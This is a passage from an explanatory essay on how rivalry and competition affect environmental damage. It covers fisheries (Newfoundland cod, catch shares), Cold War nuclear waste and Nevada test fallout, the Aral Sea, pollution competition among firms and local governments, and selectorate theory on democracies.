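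Timothy Essington (2010) studied 15 North American catch-share programmes, using direct measures of the fish population where he could. Fishing became steadier from year to year, and crews threw fewer fish back, but on average the stocks were no healthier. Crews with a guaranteed share of the catch also had less reason to hurry. Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith (2017) matched 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not, and found that catch shares lengthened the fishing season.

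Together, the later studies support a narrower claim than the 2008 paper does. Catch shares reliably slow the race among boats, but whether they also save the fish depends largely on the size of the total catch the boats share, as it did with whales.

### Newfoundland cod

Rivalry between states does not fully explain the collapse of the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Foreign trawlers took most of the catch in the 1960s, and the annual catch peaked at around 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 miles and gained control of most of the stock. The cod began to recover, but by 1992 the spawning stock had fallen by more than 90 percent from its level in the early 1960s. Canada closed the fishery that July, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The government did not formally end the moratorium until 2024.

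Some rivalry between states remained, because Spanish and Portuguese trawlers fished the part of the stock that swam beyond the 200-mile line. But Canadian boats took most of the catch in the 1980s, under quotas that the Canadian government set.

Those quotas were too high, partly because government scientists overestimated the stock. They relied in part on the catch rates of trawlers, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and skippers with better equipment knew where to find them. (Catch rates can hide a decline in the same way for the Peruvian anchovy, discussed in the previous section.) Fishermen in small inshore boats complained from the mid-1980s that their catches were shrinking. When the scientists lowered their estimates at the end of the decade, ministers cut the quotas by less than the scientists advised, because they feared job losses in a province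 with little other work. Unusually cold water may also have killed some cod, though biologists disagree about how many.

The large trawler companies had held fixed shares of the quota since the early 1980s, so they had little reason to race one another for fish, but the total quota was too high. Canada came close to being the sole owner of the stock and still destroyed most of it, through scientific error and a preference for current jobs over future fish. The collapse is consistent with McWhinnie's finding that more rivals tend to make things worse, but it shows that removing most of the foreign rivals is not enough to protect a stock.

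### The present rules

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reviewed 2,570 marine stocks in 2025 and classed 35.5 percent of them as overfished. In the 1970s the share was about 10 percent.

Subsidies lower the cost of a boat, so in the Gordon-Schaefer model they draw in more boats and leave fewer fish. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks without measures to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates. But negotiators put off the hardest part, a limit on the wider subsidies that help countries build and run oversized fleets. The agreement will lapse if members do not agree on fuller rules by September 2029, unless they decide to keep it.

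The high seas treaty, in force since January 2026, covers waters beyond any country's control. If its parties fail to reach consensus on creating a protected area there, they can do so by a three-quarters vote, and parties with no distant-water fleet can vote. Regional fisheries organisations, most of whose members fish or have waters in the region, keep the power to set catch limits. As in the whaling convention, a party that loses a vote on a protected area can exempt itself by objecting, although the treaty limits the grounds for objecting.

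## How Cold War rivalry damaged land, rivers and people

As the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build nuclear weapons, both put waste from their plutonium plants into nearby rivers. Neither government needed a clean river to keep up with the other, so the damage did little to slow them down. Whaling companies, by contrast, depended on the whales they were killing, so they suffered a loss themselves when the whales ran out.

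### Plutonium and its waste

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Workers then dissolve the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and most of the radioactive by-products stay in the liquid. A plant can put off treating this liquid without losing any plutonium, so treatment is easy to give up when there is a deadline.

The Soviet Union rushed to build Mayak because the United States already had the bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948, and its plutonium went into the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949. The plant had too little storage for its waste, so managers discharged much of it into the Techa River. In late 1951 they began sending the worst of it to Lake Karachay, a small lake beside the plant that does not drain into the river.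 They did this within three years of starting production, which suggests that they could have used a less harmful option than the river earlier.

The lake was only a temporary solution, and in the dry year of 1967, wind blew radioactive dust from its exposed bed over an area with about 40,000 inhabitants. In 1957, one of Mayak's waste tanks had exploded after its cooling failed, spreading about 2 million curies of radioactivity beyond the site. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people, many of them only after months of living on contaminated land.

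Hanford was built in a hurry during the Second World War and then expanded to compete with the Soviet Union, growing from three reactors in 1945 to eight by 1955. Water from the Columbia River passed once through each reactor core and returned to the river carrying radioactive material. But from the start, Hanford stored its most radioactive waste in underground tanks, so urgency alone cannot explain Mayak's pollution of the Techa. The Soviet Union was also poorer, had a war-damaged economy and was trying to catch up.

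Hanford's tanks were another stopgap. The 149 tanks built between 1943 and 1964 each had a single steel liner, and some were leaking by the end of the 1950s. When the tanks filled up, the plant poured weaker waste into the ground.

About 55 million gallons of the waste remain in 177 tanks, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a May 2026 report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office. Officials assume that 12 of the 43 older tanks in one part of the site are leaking. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that cleaning up Hanford would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion and take until 2086. The department began turning the less radioactive waste into glass only that year, eight decades after the plant opened.

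Part of this cost depends on the treatment chosen today. According to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), encasing more of the less radioactive waste in grout, a mixture like concrete, could save up to $210 billion. But past decisions raise the cost of grout too, because Hanford's chemists added solvents to the waste to recover uranium and other materials, and those solvents can keep grout from hardening. Companies that GAO interviewed expect to need to destroy such chemicals in 5 to 33 percent of the first batch.

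A manager with no rival might also have left the waste for later, because at a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar due in 80 years is worth about two cents today. Rivalry strengthens the temptation to delay, because a government that expects a war within a few years has even less reason to worry about the 2080s. Most of the people who will pay for the cleanup were not born when Hanford filled the tanks.

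Secrecy kept people near Mayak from objecting, as it had near Hanford. The Soviet government acknowledged the 1957 explosion only in 1989, although the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had written about it in 1976. The CIA had reports of the accident by the early 1960s but also kept them secret, so the villagers got no help from the United States.

The evidence of illness from radiation is much stronger at Mayak than at Hanford. In *Protracted Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort* (2005), Krestinina and colleagues followed nearly 30,000 people from the riverside villages. They attributed 63 percent of leukaemia deaths to radiation, but only about 2.5 percent of solid cancer deaths. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study (2004) examined 3,440 people who had been young children near Hanford during the iodine releases. Those with higher estimated doses had no more thyroid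 disease than those with lower ones. Researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades later, so they may have missed a small effect.

### The Nevada tests

The Nevada tests are the clearest case of rivalry causing damage, because the American government considered the same plan before and after its rival's advance.

In the late 1940s the United States tested atomic bombs in the Marshall Islands, thousands of miles from the laboratories that designed them. The Nevada National Security Site (2023), formerly the Nevada Test Site, traces its origins to problems with supplies, weather and security during a 1948 test series at Enewetak atoll. Military planners studied the possibility of a mainland site in a secret project called Nutmeg. Its leader, a Navy meteorologist, concluded that mainland tests would harm nobody if the testers took proper precautions. The Atomic Energy Commission still expected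 too many practical and political difficulties, so it shelved the idea unless a national emergency arose.

The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 led President Truman to speed up the weapons programme. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, took ships and aircraft that the Pacific tests needed, and the Atomic Energy Commission feared that the fighting would spread and endanger the sea routes. Truman declared a national emergency on December 16, 1950, and formally chose the Nevada site on December 18 (Fehner and Gosling, 2000, *Origins of the Nevada Test Site*). The first bomb exploded there less than six weeks later.

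Rivalry was not the only motive. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, wanted to test more often than it could in the Pacific, and a mainland site would be cheaper. But a nearby site had been cheaper in 1948 too, and the savings had not persuaded the commission then.

Without the emergency, the United States would probably have held more tests in the Marshall Islands, whose people lived under American administration but could not vote in American elections. According to American Scientist (2006), the BRAVO test of March 1954 was more powerful than its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on 64 people on Rongelap Island. A one-year-old there received an estimated thyroid dose of more than 100 gray. A gray measures the radiation energy that tissue absorbs, and natural sources outside the body deliver about a thousandth of a gray a year. The Soviet Union's first test, in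 Kazakhstan, also exposed its own people. Children 110 kilometres away received an average thyroid dose of 2.2 gray.

Once American planners had decided to hold nuclear tests on the mainland, they took some care over who would be downwind. *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers, 2021) compared possible sites using a model of how air pollution spreads from each of 3,100 counties. Tests in only 38 counties would have exposed fewer people than tests at the Nevada site. A site in New Mexico that the planners considered would have caused 2.2 times as much exposure, and one in Utah four times as much. The model does not fully account for rain, which brought down much of the fallout, but the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War* also calls Nevada perhaps the best mainland site for limiting exposure.

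After the first atomic test, in 1945, the Army doctor Stafford Warren recommended holding future tests at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. Makhijani (2022), in *US testing at the Nevada Test Site*, a paper for an anti-nuclear campaign, points out that the choice of Nevada ignored this advice. The testers generally waited for winds blowing away from Los Angeles and Las Vegas, which protected those cities but sent the fallout east, over small towns in Nevada and Utah and then across the country. The site was on Western Shoshone land.

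Before the first tests, officials handed out a flyer telling people downwind that no danger was expected outside the range. After heavy fallout in Utah in 1953, the commission issued a pamphlet that dwelt on the flash and noise of the explosions and played down radiation. Utah ranchers whose sheep had died by the thousands that spring sued the government and lost in 1956. In 1982 the judge in that case ruled that the government had deceived the court, but an appeals court overturned his decision.

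Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, but for many years only people from 22 counties could claim as downwind residents. In 2025 it widened the scheme to cover more people, including those who had lived near Coldwater Creek in Missouri, which was polluted by waste from making the first atomic bombs. That same month, researchers reported a link between living near the creek as a child and a higher risk of cancer (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Living near St. Louis-area Coldwater Creek during childhood linked with higher risk* (2025)).

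### How many people the Nevada fallout killed

The economist Keith Meyers tried to count the deaths by comparing American counties. He matched death records with National Cancer Institute estimates of how much radioactive iodine fell on each county after nearly every Nevada test from 1951 to 1958. He then compared the change in a county's death rate after its first heavy fallout with the change over the same years in counties that had not yet had any. Wind and rain largely determined where the fallout landed, so counties that received it early should not have differed much from the others in ways that affect health. Meyers also adjusted for weather, income, education and race.

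After the first heavy fallout, a county's yearly death rate rose by about 0.29 per 1,000 people, or roughly 3 percent. Cancer deaths rose by 0.04 per 1,000. Deaths from car accidents and from influenza and pneumonia, which Meyers did not expect fallout to affect, hardly changed. A year-by-year version of this comparison, applied to the whole population, implies about 360,000 extra deaths. Meyers also estimated how deaths rose with the amount of fallout, which gave lower totals.

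| Estimate of deaths from Nevada fallout | All causes | Cancer only |
|---|---|---|
| Meyers, 2017 draft | 338,000–695,000 | not estimated |
| Meyers, 2021 draft, after first heavy fallout | 360,000 | 81,000 |
| Meyers, 2021 draft, by amount of fallout | 88,000–280,000 | 21,000–59,000 |
| Clinical estimate | not estimated | about 14,500 |

For the clinical estimate, researchers work out how much radiation people received and multiply it by the risk per unit of dose, which they know mainly from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Steven Simon and André Bouville of the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2015 that the Nevada tests caused about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer and up to 12,000 deaths from other cancers. Thyroid cancer is rarely fatal. If 5 percent of the cases were fatal, as the research group IEER assumes, the total is up to about 14,500 deaths.

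Meyers's 2021 totals for all causes are therefore about 6 to 25 times the clinical estimate. He reports a smaller gap because he counts every case of thyroid cancer as a death when comparing the two.

There are several reasons to doubt the higher numbers. The study is a working paper, and its estimates changed considerably between drafts. *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers 2017) measured exposure by iodine on the ground and iodine in local milk. When Meyers compared only counties in the same state and year, iodine in milk still had a lasting link with higher death rates but iodine on the ground did not, and he left the ground result out of his totals. The main results of the 2021 draft use iodine on the ground and compare counties across the whole country, so differences between states could account for some of the effect.

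The timing in the 2021 draft is also puzzling, because the extra deaths peak four or five years after the fallout and most solid cancers take longer to develop. Most of the extra deaths are not from cancer. Radiation can damage the heart and immune system, but nobody has established that doses as low as most Americans received would kill so many people through such damage.

The clinical estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 11,300 to 220,000 cases for thyroid cancer alone. Gilbert, Huang and colleagues (2010), in *Thyroid Cancer Rates and 131I Doses from Nevada Atmospheric Nuclear Bomb Tests*, found further evidence that fallout raised the risk but could not determine by how much. Counting only cancers would also miss any deaths that fallout caused in other ways. Han (2024), in *Long-Run Effect of Radiation Exposure on Mortality*, used individual records and found that people exposed before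 the age of 15 died 16 months earlier on average. That study is unpublished too, and it relies on county fallout figures for the same tests, so errors in those figures could bias both researchers' results.

For now, a death toll in the tens of thousands is easier to defend than one in the hundreds of thousands. Either would be many times the number of victims the government has acknowledged from any single test.

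### Why the rivals stopped testing in the air

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, and had nearly gone to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba less than a year earlier.

Much of the pressure came from people outside the three governments. BRAVO's fallout had also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The American chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from thousands of scientists. In St. Louis, volunteers gathered baby teeth, in which researchers found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive material that the body stores in bone.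 In 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest against the arms race.

Fallout had become hard to hide because independent scientists could measure it in milk and teeth. American and British parents could also vote, unlike the people of Rongelap. Winds carried the debris around the world, so each government's tests contaminated its own population as well as its rival's, and this shared damage gave the rival governments a reason to agree.

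Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted to reduce tension after the Cuban crisis, and Kennedy hoped a treaty would make it harder for more countries, particularly China, to build the bomb. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had pressed for a ban for years.

The three governments had first tried to ban all tests. They stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

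Because the treaty left out underground tests, it also did little to hinder the weapons programmes. The United States had carried out a contained underground test in Nevada in 1957, so it knew the method worked. Kennedy promised his generals a vigorous underground programme to win them over. According to Meyers, the Nevada tests of 1951 to 1958 that he studied had a total explosive force equal to 992,000 tons of TNT. Underground tests there between 1963 and 1992 came to 34 million tons, about 35 times as much.

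The treaty clearly reduced exposure to fallout. The United Nations committee that studies radiation reports that the world's average yearly dose from test fallout peaked in 1963 and has since fallen by more than 90 percent. Meyers calculates that the treaty may have saved between 3 and 9.7 million American lives, but he assumes that all the later underground bombs would otherwise have exploded in the air, which is hard to believe. As he acknowledges, the move underground probably led to larger tests, and public opposition would probably have stopped testing in the air eventually. His calculation also depends on disputed death rates.

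France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France had tested its first bomb only in 1960, and China did not test one until 1964, so giving up tests in the air would have hindered their weapons programs more than those of the established powers. France continued testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its tests in the Pacific, and France announced the next year that it would move its tests underground.

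The treaty did not limit plutonium production, which continued at Hanford, in Washington State, until the late 1980s. Treating the site's waste would have cost money every year, and leaks from its tanks did not harm anyone in Moscow.

### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, was the world's fourth-largest lake in 1960. Soviet engineers diverted so much water from its two feeder rivers, mainly to grow cotton, that by 2007 it had shrunk to about a tenth of its former area. Its fishery, which had landed about 40,000 tonnes a year, was gone by the early 1980s. Wind now carries salt and farm chemicals from the dry bed over nearby towns.

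The Cold War is arguably to blame for the damage to the Aral Sea. The Soviet government wanted to be self-sufficient in cotton, which was useful for explosives as well as cloth, and a country that expects a blockade has reason to grow its own. The military also tested biological weapons on an island in the lake. One of these tests probably caused a smallpox outbreak that killed three people in the port of Aralsk in 1971.

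But most of the lake's decline is easier to explain without a foreign rival. Russia had been expanding cotton growing in the region since the nineteenth century. Soviet planners set output targets for cotton that, like the whaling fleets' targets, did not depend on the condition of the resource. Farms had to meet these targets and paid nothing for water, so they had little reason to line their canals or irrigate carefully. The geographer Philip Micklin reported in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988) that water planners had expected the lake to shrink and thought the cotton was worth more than the lake.

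The Aral Sea kept shrinking after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, because the new states along its rivers still wanted the water. Each now had a reason to take its share before its neighbours did, so rivalry may have done more harm after the Cold War than during it. Owens Lake in California also dried up, without central planning, by the mid-1920s, after Los Angeles began diverting the Owens River in 1913. In both cases, the people who decided where the water went did not depend on the lake. Kazakhstan did have towns on the Aral Sea's northern shore, and in 2005 it finished a dam that has partly restored that end of the lake.

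### Military spending and pollution

In *The Treadmill of Destruction* (2004), the sociologists Gregory Hooks and Chad Smith proposed a general explanation of military pollution. An older theory, the "treadmill of production", held that competition for profit forces companies to keep expanding and use up more of the natural world. Hooks and Smith argued that armed forces are on a separate treadmill, because each state has to match its rivals' weapons whether or not this is profitable. The damage falls on people with little power to refuse it.

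A study of US counties found more of the most dangerous former military sites, many of them littered with unexploded shells, where there was more Native American land. The government had earlier pushed Native Americans onto remote land that few settlers wanted. When the armed forces expanded in the twentieth century, they looked for cheap, empty land and found much of it nearby. This explains who suffered better than why the armed forces expanded, since the study covers one country and cannot compare strong rivalry with weak.

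Later researchers used panel data, which follow many countries over several decades. In *Militarization and the Environment* (2010), Andrew Jorgenson, Brett Clark and Jeffrey Kentor found that between 1970 and 2000, countries whose armed forces spent more per soldier tended to have higher carbon dioxide emissions, even after allowing for national income. Tanks, ships and aircraft burn far more fuel than infantry do. In *Guns versus Climate* (2023), Jorgenson and a larger group found that economic growth raised emissions more in countries that were more militarised.

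*Reducing U.S. Military Spending Could Lead to Substantial Decreases in Energy Consumption* (Ryan Thombs, Jorgenson and Clark, 2025, in *PLOS Climate*) examined American military budgets and energy use from 1975 to 2022. Spending cuts reduced the armed forces' energy use more than increases of the same size raised it. This evidence is more direct than national emissions because it measures the fuel and power that the armed forces themselves used. It shows that bigger budgets go with more energy use, but not that a rival caused the bigger budgets.

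In *The Treadmill of Destruction in Comparative Perspective*, John Hamilton Bradford and Alexander Stoner (2017) used data from 1960 to 2014 and found that the link between military spending and emissions was weaker before the 1990s than afterwards. This counts against the simplest version of the theory that the arms race drove the pollution, which predicts a strong link during the Cold War. The earlier link may appear weaker partly because the data are poor, since the Soviet Union kept its real military budget secret, or because armies then relied more on conscripts and less on fuel.

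Carbon dioxide is also a poor measure of the damage done by the arms race. National carbon emissions records do not include the waste in Hanford's tanks or the strontium in the Techa, and no comparable international record exists for radioactive or toxic military waste.

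## How competition among firms and local governments affects pollution

Most companies that pollute would risk losing customers to rivals if they paid to pollute less. Suppose several cement makers sell at $100 a tonne and earn a profit of $2, and a dust filter would cost $3 a tonne. A company that installs the filter alone must either lose a dollar on every tonne or charge more than its rivals and lose sales. If a law makes every company install filters, the price can rise to about $103 without putting any of them at a disadvantage. A monopolist could pay for the filter out of its larger profits, though it has no reason to unless someone forces it to.

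Local governments face a similar choice when they enforce such a law. A county that insists on filters may lose the next cement plant to a neighbour that doesn't. A county also has little reason to pay for a clean river if the benefit goes to the county downstream, whether or not the two compete for factories.

### Smog tests in New York

Many American states require emissions tests for cars and leave the testing to private garages. New York fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study, so garages can compete by passing cars that should fail but not by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and allowed for the make, model, age and mileage of the cars.

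About 93 percent of cars passed the emissions test. Each additional competing garage raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Garages want drivers to return for repairs, which earn them far more than the test, and drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

Better-kept cars in busy neighbourhoods probably don't explain the higher pass rates. Stations that test only their own fleets, such as police cars or an electricity company's vans, have no customers to lose, and extra stations nearby did not raise their pass rates. Rivals also had the most effect where cheating was easiest. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's error codes, but this also resets several indicators that come back only after about 50 miles of driving. The test allowed two missing indicators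 on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. An extra rival raised their pass rate by about 0.25 points and hardly changed that of the newer ones.

New stations responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. They were at greater risk of failing, and about three-quarters of them closed within two years.

The effect is convincing but small. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies estimating that garages using an older kind of test fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. The average New York garage had 1.6 rivals within two blocks, which would explain about two in every hundred. But drivers can go further than two blocks to find a lenient garage, so competition as a whole probably does more harm than the study could measure.

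### Logging permits in Indonesia

After President Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesia gave its district governments more power and let districts split. The number of districts on the main forest islands grew from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008. A logging company needed a permit from only one district, whether legal or bought with a bribe, so districts competed to sell them. *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2012) measured forest loss from satellite images, because official figures miss illegal logging. Because districts split at different times, the researchers could compare provinces that had just gained a district with others on the same islands that had not.

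Adding one district to a province raised yearly deforestation there by about 3.9 percent at once and 8.2 percent after three years. The price of wood fell by about 3.4 percent over the three years. Both changes fit Cournot's model of competition, in which each seller decides how much to sell and takes the others' sales as given. A district that sells more permits lowers the price of wood across the province but bears only part of the loss.

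In a simple version of the model, an extra district raises logging by the fraction 1/(*n*² − *n*/ε), where *n* is the number of districts and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The average province had 5.5 wood-producing districts, and ε was about 2.3, so the model predicts a rise of 3 to 4 percent. That is close to the immediate effect but less than half the effect after three years. With 11 districts, one more would raise logging by less than 1 percent.

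In this model, a province with a single government would log less, but only to keep the price up, as the Norwegian whaling companies did. Like the fishery models, the model leaves out harm to outsiders, such as the people who live in the forest.

The extra logging after a district split grew over time, and it hardly differed between the part with the old government and the part with the new one. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that new district governments were too disorganised to stop illegal loggers. In that case, the extra logging should have been worst just after the split and in the part with the new government.

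By contrast, Cisneros, Kis-Katos and Reiners (2023) found in *Losing Territory* that new districts had 35 percent less deforestation than existing ones. They compared about 14,000 villages near the new borders from 115 splits between 2002 and 2014. They think the new governments could not yet attract farming investment, in which case disorganisation protected the forest for a while. Both studies could be right about their main findings, because a comparison across a border cannot show whether the province as a whole lost more forest. But their results differ on how old and new districts compare, so it is still unclear which districts did the extra clearing.

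National policy can also affect deforestation even when no new districts are created. Indonesia's forest loss rose 66 percent in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia's deforestation surges 66% in 2025, reversing years of decline* (2026), although the number of districts had barely changed for a decade. The campaign group that compiled the figures blamed the increase on decisions by the present and previous national governments.

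### Pollution at borders

The economist Hilary Sigman compared monitoring stations on international and domestic rivers in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001). Stations just upstream of a border recorded more pollution, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how she allowed for other differences between countries. Her 2005 study of American states found a smaller effect. Where the federal government let a state run its own water-pollution permits, water quality downstream was about 4 percent worse.

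Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found more large dams in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and international financing reduce the problem. The American Economic Association reports that other researchers have found dirtier water near borders in the European Union and southern Brazil.

These comparisons show that governments neglect people across a border, but they don't show that the governments are competing. China offers better evidence about competition, because its provincial leaders compete for promotion by the central government. For years the central government judged them mainly on economic growth, so they had good reason to attract factories, including polluting ones. A factory near the downstream border brought as much growth as one elsewhere in the province, but sent its waste to the next province.

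In 2005 the government set a binding national target for chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of how much oxygen the waste in a river uses up. It warned that it would discipline or remove officials who missed their targets, and held upstream provinces responsible for pollution that reached their neighbours. COD then averaged 10.49 milligrams per litre at provincial borders and 7.04 elsewhere.

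Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013) followed 499 river monitoring stations from 2004 to 2010 in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*. Chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of organic pollution, fell almost everywhere, but it fell faster at provincial borders. They estimate that about 70 percent of the 2005 gap between border stations and other stations had disappeared by 2010. COD at the borders fell fastest where the leaders on both sides were 60 or younger and still had a realistic chance of promotion. New paper mills also opened farther from the border stations than before, which matters because the paper industry accounted for almost a third of industrial COD but only about 2.5 percent of industrial output.

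Chinese officials still competed for promotion after 2005, but they now had to cut chemical oxygen demand (COD) to win it. They made no such effort on lead, mercury, petroleum and phenol, which are more dangerous to health but didn't count toward promotion. These pollutants fell no faster at provincial borders than elsewhere. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015), the published version of the study, also contrasts the progress on targeted pollutants with the record on heavy metals.

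The one exception in the 2013 draft is dissolved oxygen, which had no target and rose faster at the borders. The draft counts this as more pollution, but rivers with more oxygen are usually cleaner, and lower COD should raise oxygen levels.

The study has only one year of data from before the target, so the border stations may already have been catching up. But other research supports its account of how officials behaved. UChicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes a study in which local officials enforced water rules on factories that the central government could track and let others keep polluting. A monitoring station detects only pollution from upstream, so a factory just downstream of one could escape attention.

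### When competition makes products cleaner

Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou, Ralf Martin and Alexandra Roulet argue in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023) that competition can also push companies towards cleaner technology. If buyers care about the environment, they value a cleaner car more, and a company with close rivals has the most to gain from inventing one.

Researchers combined patents from more than 8,500 firms in the car industry between 1998 and 2012 with surveys of environmental attitudes in the countries where each firm did business. The patents covered both clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid engines, and conventional ones. Firms whose buyers cared more about the environment did more clean research, and the effect was stronger where competition was tougher. Plausible increases in both environmental concern and competition could encourage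 clean innovation as much as a large rise in fuel prices.

This is good evidence about research but weaker evidence about pollution, because competition also makes cars cheaper, so people may buy and drive more of them. Countries with green-minded buyers also tend to have green-minded voters, so it is hard to separate the effect of buyers' preferences from that of regulation.

Competition can also make pollution rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). A carmaker that must meet California's strict standards to sell cars there may prefer to build one clean model for every market. It then has a reason to support the same standards elsewhere, because they impose costs on rivals that have not adapted. German carmakers, which exported heavily to the United States, supported stricter European standards for this reason.

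American law lets other states copy California's car standards, and more than a dozen have done so. But California needs federal permission to set them. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling that permission for several recent rules, including one to phase out sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

David Konisky (2007) studied how American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States adjusted their enforcement in response to the states they competed with for investment. In a race to the bottom, states would follow rivals that relaxed enforcement but not rivals that tightened it, and Konisky did not find this pattern.

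### Do firms move to lax countries?

The California effect works best for products, because a government can keep polluting cars off its roads. It has less control when a product is clean but the foreign factory that makes it pollutes, and strict rules at home might cause factories to move abroad.

Companies respond to differences in pollution rules within a country. American counties that fail federal air standards have to regulate polluters more strictly, and Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson (2000) found that this cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Some of those plants presumably opened in other counties instead.

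It is rarely worth moving a factory abroad to avoid pollution rules, because for most factories pollution control costs little compared with wages, energy and transport. Rema Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals facing tougher clean-air rules increased their foreign assets by about 5 percent, but not particularly in poor countries. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that air pollution from American manufacturing fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, mostly because factories made the same products more cleanly, not because dirty industries moved overseas.

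Lead battery recycling is an exception. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that lead levels fell sharply near American recycling plants, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants became less healthy compared with those born slightly further away.

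The European Union is trying to remove the advantage of producing in a country with weaker climate rules. Since January 2026, its carbon border charge has applied to imports of cement, steel and several other goods. The charge covers greenhouse gases but not local pollutants such as lead.

### Customers and voters

Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab (1988) identified conditions under which competition for investment does not cause a race to the bottom. In their model, towns attract factories by relaxing pollution rules, which raises local wages. But the residents who breathe the smoke also choose the rules, so they stop relaxing them when the extra wages are no longer worth the dirtier air. The result does not hold if the smoke drifts into the next town, or if officials care more about revenue than about residents.

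More generally, competition is likely to reduce pollution if the people harmed by the pollution are voters who can remove the officials responsible or customers who will pay for cleaner products. It is likely to increase pollution if they are neither, like the families near the Mexican battery plants. In China, residents could not vote out their provincial leaders, so they depended on the central government to punish pollution, which it did only for the pollutants it had chosen to target.

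People often can't protect the air they breathe through their choices as customers. New York drivers breathe the city's air, but one more dirty car hardly changes it, so each driver prefers the lenient garage. As voters, the same drivers can support a rule that covers every car. Customers also have to know what they are buying. Volkswagen sold "clean diesel" cars to environmentally minded Americans until 2015, when regulators revealed that the company had used software to cheat on emissions tests and that some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

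## Whether democracies protect the environment better than autocracies

People who breathe a factory's smoke have more influence over the factory if they can vote. This is a reason to expect cleaner air in democracies, and studies of city air mostly find it. The evidence that democracies emit less greenhouse gas is much weaker, and close elections seem to speed up deforestation.

### How many supporters a leader needs

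The best-known version of the argument is selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders mainly want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office, which might be a few generals in a dictatorship or about half the voters in a democracy.

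Suppose a leader has a budget of 100 to spend on either private payments to the coalition or cleaning up a river, and the clean-up is worth 1 to each resident. With ten supporters in the coalition, each would receive 10 and prefer the money, but with 1,000, each would receive 0.1 and prefer the clean-up. Their preference changes at 100 supporters, however many people live in the country. If the country has 50,000 residents, a leader with ten supporters forgoes a clean-up worth 50,000 in total to hand out 100.

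Supporters in a small coalition also tend to be more loyal. If a dictator picks ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, one who defects to a rival has perhaps a 1 percent chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition. The dictator can therefore underpay them and keep the difference. A leader who needs 1,000 supporters out of 2,000 has to do more to keep them loyal, because a defector's chance is 50 percent.

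Widening the vote gives some previously excluded people a say in who leads. It does nothing for people in the next country downstream or people not yet born, because leaders give no weight to those people's gains from a clean river, whether they need ten supporters or 1,000 to stay in power.

Even insiders may prefer something else to a clean river. If the same 100 would buy a road worth 2 to each resident, the 1,000 supporters would choose the road. Climate policy is particularly disadvantaged because most of its benefits go to other countries and later generations. If a climate measure were worth only 0.05 to each resident, the supporters would prefer even payments of 0.1.

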